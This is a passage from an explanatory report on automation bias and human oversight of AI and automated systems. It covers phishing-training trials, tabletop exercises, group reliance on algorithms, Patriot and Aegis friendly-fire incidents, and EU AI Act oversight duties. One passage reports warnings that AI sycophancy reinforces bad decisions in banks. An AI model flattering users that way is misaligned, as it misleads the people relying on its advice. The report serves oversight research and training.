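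That increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion, offered a simple rule or urged people to report suspicious emails. But the university did not assign pages at random. It paired each one with a particular email, so the emails may explain some of the difference. For people who keep clicking regardless of which page they see, technical protection is a better use of resources than training. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers recommend two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and password managers that won't fill in a password on a fake site.

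### The case for continuing

Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, who admits that he is biased, replied to the hospital trial in SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*. He objected that such studies never run programmes as his company recommends, with both training and tests at least monthly. The objection is partly fair, because the hospital tested people about once a month but gave no training that month to anyone who did not click. Grimes also said that fewer than 3% of his company's customers had a data breach while they were customers, whereas four in ten companies have one every year. But companies that buy training may also take security more seriously in other ways, and he did not say whether both figures count breaches the same way.

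His stronger argument is that filters will always let some deceptive emails reach staff. This is a reason to want alert employees, but it doesn't show that training makes them more alert. The argument also applies less to two-factor authentication and password managers, which can still protect an account after someone has been fooled.

Other defenders want to judge the exercises by what staff report. Sophos, a security company that has tested its own employees since 2019, says it measures success rather than failure. Reports are valuable because one alert person can protect everyone else. In their 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The team estimates that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between eight and 25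 would report it, one of them very probably within five minutes. During the trial's last five months, staff reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns.

The false alarms were manageable. Of 7,191 reports about emails that weren't part of the experiment, about half concerned harmless messages. Software handled most of these, leaving about 1.5 emails a day for a person to examine. A needless report does much less harm than a needless refusal, because someone else can quickly check it.

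However, in the trial by Rozema and Davis, the first report came before the first click for only nine of the 17 emails that drew both. There is also little evidence that training increases reporting. Rozema and Davis found no significant effect, and the hospital trial did not measure it. The reporting button, and a security team that acts on reports quickly, may help more than the training.

Punishment could undermine this benefit, because employees who fear it may hide their mistakes. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, notes that some claims of this kind have not been tested directly. Its survey of people who run awareness programmes found that more than 90% of organisations use sanctions. The warnings copied to managers did reduce mistakes, but an organisation that uses them should check that reports don't fall too. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises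 organisations to abandon the culture of blame but keep training staff to spot suspicious links, partly because their reports provide useful intelligence.

### What applies to over-trust in AI

The hospital trial gives reason for caution about the encouraging results from flight and process-control simulators. Volunteers in those experiments gave the training their full attention and were usually tested soon afterwards. Ho and colleagues cite a laboratory phishing study in which people spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas most hospital staff spent a few seconds on theirs. A course on automation bias may likewise lose much of its effect if busy reviewers can close it. Organisations should set aside time for the course and compare trained with untrained reviewers on the same planted errors.

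Reporting is probably useful for AI output too. When a reviewer notices that someone has tampered with an AI system's output, colleagues who use the same system may soon see the same thing, and a report button would let the reviewer warn them. Warnings like those placed on suspicious emails are harder to apply to AI output. In the 15-month trial, a short warning above the simulated emails cut clicks from 3,964 to 1,427, but the researchers knew which emails to mark. An organisation that could reliably identify wrong AI output would not need a person to look for it.

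Refusing by default is also more practical with email than with AI output. An employee can ignore most unexpected emails without harm, and a simple rule such as "don't log in through a link" covers many cases. A reviewer who ignored most AI output would have no use for the AI. The output comes from a tool that the employer has approved and that is usually right. Reminders seem to help with phishing because staff already know the signs but fail to look for them, whereas finding an AI system's errors can take expert knowledge.

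Learning to suspect emails is also unlikely to make people more suspicious of AI systems. In the Berlin simulator, students who had experienced missed alarms from an automated aid were no better at catching its wrong diagnoses. Distrusting a stranger's email and doubting a familiar assistant have even less in common than noticing those two kinds of error.

Planted errors in AI output could still work even though phishing training had small effects. Embedded training reaches only people who have just made a mistake, and at the hospital it could reach them at most once a month. A reviewer of AI output could face planted errors every day and get feedback on each one, as airport screeners do with fictional threats. If alertness fades within weeks, that frequency could make a large difference. Testing this would require a control group that faces the same planted errors without feedback, with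 software blocking any errors the group approves.

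## Group exercises and cross-functional review

Simulated phishing and planted errors mostly test people individually. But a reviewer who notices a bad AI decision may lack the authority to stop it, and colleagues may each assume that someone else is checking. To find such problems, organisations run tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an invented incident with a facilitator. They also hold cross-functional reviews, in which people from several departments, such as security, legal and operations, examine a real system or decision together.

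### An exercise about AI in recruitment

The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) contains three one-hour exercises for organisations that use AI. In one of them, "The Invisible Shortlist", the use of an AI tool to screen job applicants raises concerns about fairness, transparency and discrimination. A recruiter who reads only such a tool's shortlist makes an omission error whenever the tool wrongly leaves someone out.

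The exercise is for three to five people, including the facilitator. They can be staff, executives or board members. The National AI Centre recommends a mix of roles and does not expect technical knowledge. For a recruitment tool, a sensible team would include someone from human resources, a hiring manager, a lawyer and whoever handles the supplier's contract.

Participants read the centre's general guidance on AI beforehand, but first see the scenario on the day. The facilitator presents it in ten minutes, and the team discusses it for another ten. For the next half hour, the facilitator introduces "injects", prepared updates that make the situation more difficult. Meanwhile the team works through these questions:

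- Who is accountable for recruitment decisions that the AI supports?
- How does the organisation find and manage bias?
- Where do human judgement and oversight come into the process?
- How does it involve staff, applicants and workforce representatives?
- What controls apply to a tool that a supplier provides?

In the last ten minutes, the team chooses up to three priority problems and one to three actions it could realistically start within a few months, and decides who is responsible for them. The team does not have to agree on one correct answer or work out how the tool works.

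Facilitators should press for specifics. If someone says they would check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. These questions can expose a gap everyone had overlooked. For example, human resources may believe the supplier tests the tool for bias, while the contract leaves this to the customer. The centre also wants a no-blame discussion, which should make it easier for a recruiter to admit that they never look at rejected applications.

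### What exercises and reviews can change

Over-trust does the most harm where nobody is responsible for checking the AI's decisions. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), which discusses academic peer review among other cases, argues that institutions should identify the judgements that a person must understand, defend and take responsibility for correcting. A tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to find out which of these judgements nobody is responsible for.

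A cross-functional review can also supply knowledge that the usual reviewer lacks. In the coin-flip trial, a member of the farming cooperative might have known at once whether yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost mattered more.

Teams can also rehearse stopping an AI system. ITPro's *Simulating attacks* distinguishes guided discussions from live-play exercises, in which staff must respond without notice or a script. A discussion may reveal that nobody knows who can order a shutdown. A live exercise can also show whether the person with that authority is reachable at night, whether the off switch works, and whether staff can do the job by hand in the meantime. If a system approves 600 payments an hour and the team takes three hours to find someone who can order the shutdown, it will approve 1,800 more payments in that time.

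These changes improve the organisation but don't make anyone better at recognising wrong output. The new owner of a check may still approve everything. The Australian exercises can't test recognition either, because participants know from the start that something has gone wrong. An organisation could write its own exercise in which the team receives an ordinary-looking shortlist that omits a strong applicant. The facilitator would then wait to see whether anyone asks about the rejected applications. Other teams would need to receive a sound shortlist, so that the facilitator can see whether they raise false alarms.

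### What is known about their effects

Security teams have used tabletop exercises for much longer than AI teams, but accounts of their benefits come largely from firms that sell them. Datta, in *From Tabletop to Reality*, lists ten problems that exercises repeatedly reveal, including plans that don't say who does what, uncertainty about who can declare a crisis, and legal staff who join too late. SANS, which published the list, sells such exercises, and Datta doesn't report how many organisations had each problem. The list is best read as a practitioner's observations, which are useful for choosing what to test but can't show that exercises fix the problems they reveal.

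The security specialists ITPro interviewed recommend an exercise at least once a year, or every three to six months for inexperienced teams. One warns that an exercise is useful only if the organisation evaluates what happened and changes its plans. Such an evaluation covers how the team performed on the day and which gaps it found. The National AI Centre's template likewise includes insights and next steps. ITPro, Datta and the National AI Centre give no data on whether participants later checked AI output more carefully or stopped a failing system sooner.

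Better evidence would not be hard to collect. An organisation with 20 teams could pick ten at random to do the exercise now and let the others do it six months later. Before the second group starts, the organisation could check how many of the agreed actions the first group has completed, time both groups in an unannounced shutdown drill, and compare their catch rates and false alarm rates on the same seeded cases. The exercise might well improve shutdown times without changing catch rates.

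### Groups and individuals with the same advice

The evidence is better on whether groups resist wrong AI advice. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked members of the public to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw each defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, an algorithm some US states have used for this purpose. After nine practice cases with feedback, 93 people judged six cases alone, while 92 groups of two or three discussed theirs in an online chat until they agreed.

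| Result | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the algorithm when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups over-relied on the algorithm more than individuals did and under-relied on it less, and the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.25 for both, counting rejection of a wrong prediction as a hit and rejection of a right one as a false alarm. Discussion made people more willing to accept the algorithm's answer but no better at telling when it was wrong.

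Groups' greater willingness to accept an algorithm's predictions would usually help if the algorithm were highly accurate. It would be a weakness if an attacker had altered the output, since groups rejected only 32% of wrong predictions, compared with 47% for individuals.

One possible reason is that some groups used the algorithm as a tiebreaker when they could not agree. In the chat logs, one member wrote, "let's just go with the machine". Groups that overturned a wrong prediction were more confident in their decision than individuals who did so. Chiang and colleagues suspect that this happens when one member strongly disagrees with the algorithm. If so, a reviewer with relevant knowledge who speaks up could make a large difference.

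The rule for reaching a decision probably matters as well. Suppose two people judge each case separately, and either can reject the prediction. If their errors were independent and occurred at the individuals' rates, they would reject 72% of wrong predictions but also 60% of right ones. That many false alarms would be unacceptable in routine work, but might be tolerable for a rare action that could destroy a company's data. A review team should at least decide in advance what happens when its members disagree, so that the machine's prediction is not accepted by default.

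Unlike most review teams, these groups had anonymous members who met once and had little relevant expertise. In a pilot study, people without the algorithm were right only 47.5% of the time, so members often had little knowledge to share. Also, 22 of the 93 individuals had been meant to join a group but could not form one, which slightly weakens the randomized comparison.

Mixing people with different ways of thinking did not reliably make decisions more accurate either. The 13 groups whose members differed most in how they judged defendants followed the algorithm 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other groups. The evidence is weak because there were so few diverse groups, but it suggests that members of a cross-functional team should be chosen for what they know about the decision, since disagreement alone may only replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

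### Professional teams with their own information

Experienced teams can do much better. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in a US child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the risk that a child would later enter foster care, and did so in at least 73% of those decisions.

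Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with a score, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through old records and paid more attention to things the score did not capture, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

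This is strong evidence that a team can use AI advice while still using its own judgement. It doesn't show that working in a team was the reason, because the teams weren't compared with social workers deciding alone. The algorithm appeared to reduce inequalities more in larger teams, but the agency did not assign workers to teams at random. The social workers' own expertise and information are a more likely explanation for the contrast with Chiang's groups. That supports adding a reviewer with different knowledge more than adding another who sees the same information.

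Newer experiments have added AI systems to the group. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made 50 predictions with advice from several AIs, and conformed more when the AIs agreed. One dissenting AI relieved some of the pressure to conform but didn't necessarily make people more accurate. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) studied pairs of people in discussion with an AI agent. Participants with stronger preferences said they left less of the work to others when the screen placed the AI at a "roundtable" than when it was at the edge or in a separate room. Their partners reported no such difference, and the experiment relied on self-reported effort. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, in *When in Doubt!*, note that researchers still understand little about how groups work with AI.

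### When reviewers rely on each other

Reviewers also tend to relax when others share the job. In Skitka's simulator, students who flew in pairs caught no more automation errors than those who flew alone, and social loafing was one possible reason. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested that explanation by counting how often people cross-checked an automated system. People who worked with a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners found no more failures than one person working alone.

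Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors. Two such reviewers working independently would together catch 96%. If each catches 25% fewer because the other is there, their individual rates drop to 60% and their combined rate to 84%, which is 4 percentage points better than one reviewer alone. That gain would disappear if both missed the same error 20% of the time, instead of the 16% expected if their misses were independent.

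Participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams found more failures. This is consistent with the earlier finding that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Individual feedback seems to have kept people from checking less when they shared the work, but it didn't make them more vigilant than they would have been alone.

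Hiding the first reviewer's findings from the second also helps. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets in a task modelled on reading mammograms. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks searched for less time than the first inspectors, while those who could not see the marks showed no sign of reduced effort. In both experiments, pairs still found more targets than people working alone, so a second check can be worthwhile even when it is less thorough.

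Cymek also describes an earlier study of document checking in which second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader had been highly reliable, but not when the first reader had been less reliable. A person reviewing the output of a good AI system is in much the same position as someone checking a reliable colleague's work.

Double checks in hospitals can become a formality. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify high-risk medicines before giving them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports insufficient evidence that this reduces errors compared with a single check. In one study, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague, and either nurse may leave the responsibility to the other. Two signatures on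 an AI decision would be equally weak evidence that two people had examined it.

### What banks report

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey in which 230 US bank professionals chose the human factor they considered the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives with 27%. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how often staff miss errors. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank, said he could see "where verification doesn't happen like it should".

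*Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) reports warnings that AI reinforces bad decisions and reduces diversity of thought in banks. If every member of a credit committee consults the same AI before a meeting, their agreement is weaker evidence of a sound decision than it appears. According to *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* (Martin, 2026), research by the Australian bank and MIT supports "beneficial friction", steps that slow staff down so that they rely less on AI.

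Consultant Leigh Coney makes the most detailed suggestions in American Banker: planting errors in AI output, rotating reviews between teams, bringing in outside experts and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes. The article doesn't report that any bank has done these things, and it gives no outcome data. Appointing a skeptic could even encourage the rest of the team to relax. Coney would share the results of planted errors with the team anonymously to avoid blame, but the experiment on shared monitoring suggests that reviewers should also receive their own results, because people checked less when they expected only the team's performance to count.

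## How the US Army and Navy trained operators of automated air defences

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both use radar to find and track aircraft and missiles, and both can fire interceptor missiles without a human command. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues argue that, despite the similar technology, the Army taught crews to trust the system, while the Navy preferred to leave decisions to sailors. If they are right, training and doctrine (official guidance on how to fight) can create automation bias or limit it.

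### What the systems automate

Patriot and Aegis have different names for their settings, but the settings do much the same things:

| Setting | What the system does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and tracks objects | Decides whether each is friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Also labels each object | Chooses targets and fires |
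| Semi-automatic engagement | Also picks out the threats | Decides whether to fire |
| Automatic engagement | Also fires | Can stop the engagement |

Both systems label objects partly by their speed and position, and partly by "identification friend or foe" (IFF). The radar unit sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed will not reply, and neither will an enemy.

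Two operators in a van control a Patriot battery's radar and launchers, and a battalion command post coordinates several vans. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors share the work of identifying an aircraft.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic setting to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is much less to mistake for a missile. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was that units should not use the setting. In the 1991 Gulf War, they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage every step. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. By 2002, automatic engagement was the default in Army guidance.

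### The British Tornado

On March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the operators saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, got no answer and fired. Firing complied with their rules for self-defence, and the American inquiry found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

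The crew had little information that could contradict the display. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could not use the simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic.

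Waiting may have been the best check, because the system would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the mislabelling to the aircraft's destruction, which would include the interceptor's flight. The operators might have been able to ask the neighbouring battery about friendly aircraft if they had a minute, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the symbol.

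The crew had so little time and contrary evidence that their decision is a doubtful example of automation bias. The case for over-trust is stronger for the people who prepared them. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. Trainers had taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry listed training and firing doctrine as contributory factors, along with the IFF fault, the missing codes, the rules of engagement and the aircraft's route.

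### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders left the Patriot batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby to give themselves time for a second look before a battery fired.

In April, two batteries and a command centre concluded that an Iraqi missile was approaching, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had created a false radar track and there was no missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor, searching for the missile, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

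Agreement between the two batteries was weak confirmation because both used the same kind of radar and software. Over-trust in the label was only part of the cause. The officer also either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The standby arrangement was supposed to add a human decision, but the command to prepare was also the command to fire. Any organisation that adds an approval step to an automated system should check for this fault. An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand because the officer did not stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

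Nobody planted the false track. An enemy able to create one deliberately could have turned the battery against its own side.

Kahn and colleagues count a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery. The pilot decided to fire, so the incident is not evidence that Patriot crews trusted their system too much.

### Nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

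The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reports that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the war. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. They also fired on two friendly aircraft, which is one wrong engagement for every 20,500 flights but 18% of the 11 engagements. With so few engagements, the underlying share of wrong engagements could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

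Crews therefore had some reason to trust the system. When Patriot fired, the label "missile" had been right nine times out of 11, and ignoring a real missile could have killed many soldiers. But all nine correct labels were for ballistic missiles, and the only supposed anti-radiation missile that Patriot engaged was the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but to calibrate their trust, crews needed to know that success against ballistic missiles was no reason to believe the anti-radiation label. The counts also leave out any false labels that crews recognised before firing.

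The Defense Science Board blamed the operators' training, but also poor identification friend or foe (IFF) performance and weak data links between air defence systems. Exercises had already revealed the IFF problem, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

### How the two services differed

Before 2003, Patriot training concentrated on routine drills. Hawley's 2007 report quotes an Army inquiry that criticised "rote drills" and said the system was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Crews earned certification by completing procedures correctly, so they could qualify without showing that they could spot when the system had mislabelled a target. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misidentified aircraft, but this information did not reach the training courses.

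For the Navy, Kahn and colleagues cite the larger number of people involved and a 1991 training manual, which warns that IFF equipment may not be working and advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that does not answer. This evidence is thinner than theirs for the Army, with no comparable detail on how the Navy certified its sailors or how experienced they were. The manual also says that if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a Navy crew following it might also have fired on the Tornado.

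The two services also had different jobs. Patriot's assigned role in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for a decision, and a battery could be almost alone on the battlefield. An Aegis cruiser has a room full of people and its own powerful sensors. The Army might therefore have relied more on automation than the Navy even if it had used the Navy's training. A fair comparison of their safety would require knowing how many times each service had to decide whether to fire, which Kahn and colleagues do not report.

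The Army's history supports their argument better than the comparison with the Navy does. The automatic setting already existed in 1984, but the Army first advised against using it and later made it the default. This change is not a clean test of the argument, because Patriot was also given the job of defending against ballistic missiles between the two policies.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The Navy's preference for human decisions did not prevent a much deadlier mistake. On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus airliner, killing all of the nearly 300 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. A naval analyst interviewed by the American Homefront Project (2025) says the crew believed an F-14 fighter was beginning an attack.

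The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation, but they also cite research that points to the design of the display and to confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. People can misread a display without deciding to distrust it. The error resembles the "looking but not seeing" of the Berlin experiments.

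The 1991 manual appeared three years after this disaster, so it can't show how the Navy trained the Vincennes crew. Its caution may even be a response to what happened.

### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their report, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, mistook two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea for missiles fired by Houthi forces in Yemen. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other. The crew of the downed jet ejected and survived.

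The Gettysburg's IFF had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over and did not know about the fault. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy inquiry, which blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and a data link were working. No one ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing, even after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us".

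This crew had more information than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. According to Task & Purpose, the inquiry found that people across the group of ships had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues stepping in firmly when they see a mistake. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its group.

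The Navy had warned its sailors about faulty IFF 33 years earlier, but a general warning is little help to a shift that does not know its own equipment has failed that night. The Tornado's crew did not know about their fault either. After that accident, a senior British commander recommended two measures that don't depend on anyone remembering to be suspicious: a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

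### What the Army changed after 2003

The first changes restricted how units used Patriot. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) describes an Army briefing that urged units to operate Patriot manually and to avoid leaving batteries on their own. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again in that war, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so the lack of further accidents is not evidence of better judgement. Hawley points out that getting such permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile attack allows.

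The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight of firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Trainees learned to query the system to confirm or reject its labels. The Army also no longer considered two people in a van enough, so it tested a new command post modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser.

Hawley reported in 2007 that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new software and the new command post. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance, so the test was not a fair trial of better training. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Training had not become much longer, and operators still moved on before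 they were fully proficient. Neither account gives error rates, so the mistakes may have become less frequent.

*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 29 people who operated Patriot or trained and evaluated its crews. The interviewees ranked eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. Automation bias averaged 3.0, while an incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9. Most said the Army's emphasis on automation bias in training would keep them from simply accepting the system's firing decisions.

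That confidence is weak evidence of how carefully they check. Patriot's technical specialists seemed more worried about automation bias than other soldiers, though the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. The high ranking for understanding the system is more useful, because an operator who doesn't know how a fault or setting affects the labels has no particular reason to doubt them. Training still concentrated on how to operate the system, so Drzymala and colleagues recommend teaching why it behaves as it does.

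Keeping crews alert is harder. The general who asked Hawley to investigate the 2003 incidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Deployed Patriot crews typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time but rarely practise monitoring for that long beforehand. The Army could run full-length shifts in simulators and show each crew either a simulated attack or a false track near the end. Giving a random half of the crews practice on false tracks beforehand would test whether it prevents wrong shots and whether it makes crews too slow to stop real missiles.

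## The European Union's rules on human oversight

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, includes a warning that names automation bias. It appears in Article 14, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 does not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

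### Who must do what, and from when

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, or because it is part of a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems are high-risk. General coding agents are not on either list, so Article 14 would not cover most of the approval requests that programmers receive from Claude Code.

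| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the AI literacy of staff | February 2, 2025 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it | December 2, 2027 (Annex III) or August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Appoint suitable overseers and monitor the system | The same dates as Article 14 |

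The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output, stop the system safely and "remain aware" that people tend to over-rely on such output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. Separate confirmation matters because second inspectors tend to search less when they can see what the first one found.

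The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch, because the deployer controls the workload and working conditions that help cause the bias, yet the Act gives the explicit duty about awareness only to the provider.

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, but in a weaker form than before. Until July 2026, organisations had to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy as best they could. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support literacy, and made clear that nobody has to guarantee any person's level. Legislators wanted to reduce the burden on smaller companies. The practical change may be small, since the Commission had already advised employers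 in *EU Commission AI literacy questions and answers* that they did not have to measure what their staff knew. Losing the stricter training rule may not matter much for security either, because there is little evidence that general AI courses protect people from wrong advice.

The same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also kept an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the new duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling the same model. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without being subject to either article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

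### A bank's credit-scoring tool

Suppose a software company releases a credit-scoring tool in 2028 and a bank buys it. The tool recommends refusing a loan to a nurse who has just moved from abroad, mainly because she has only eight months of credit history in the country.

The software company must give the loan officer enough information to interpret the score and a way to override it and to stop the tool. If the tool is less accurate for people with short credit histories, the officer needs to know. A paragraph in the manual would be a weak way to meet the duty on automation bias, because the law requires effective oversight and a permanent "Verify" label made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator. The company might do better to have the officer make a provisional decision on some applications before seeing the score.

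The bank must choose an officer who can judge credit applications, and it must train that officer. Sensible training would cover why short histories lead to errors in the tool's recommendations, which other documents to request, and how to overrule a recommendation. The officer also needs the authority to overrule the tool and enough time to read the file, and would have neither if required to process 100 applications a day and get a manager's signature for each override.

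Article 26 also obliges the bank to tell applicants that it uses the system and to keep the system's logs, normally for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance automatically meets the general duty to monitor the system. Before first using the system, the bank must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe its oversight measures, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains. A bank that builds its own system has the provider's duties as well.

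An inspector could reasonably ask for:

- the provider's instructions, including the tool's known weaknesses
- the names of the overseers, their training records and their written authority to override
- the bank's assessment of the effects on fundamental rights
- logs of recommendations, and the bank's records of final decisions
- results of any seeded tests, although neither article explicitly requires one

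IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person is trained or has the power to refuse.

### Why over-reliance is hard to prove

The bank can easily document awareness with a signed statement that the officer has read about automation bias, but showing that the officer doesn't over-rely on the tool is much harder. Suppose the tool makes 2,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and the officer overrides 20. The override count doesn't show whether the officer caught every error or rejected 20 sound recommendations and missed every error. Review times help only a little, because people can look at the evidence without taking it in, as some did in the Berlin simulator.

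The bank will often never find out which recommendations were wrong. If it refuses the nurse, nobody learns whether she would have repaid. If it lends to someone with a 3% risk of default and that person defaults, the decision may still have been sound. Laux and Ruschemeier consider the lack of a known right answer a major obstacle to enforcement, particularly where oversight is supposed to protect people's rights as well as accuracy.

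The Act also does not set a minimum share of bad cases that reviewers must catch. Article 14 leaves open whether a reviewer who stops 14% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, provides effective oversight. A single legal minimum would be easy to evade, because a bank could test its reviewers with obvious errors and report a high catch rate.

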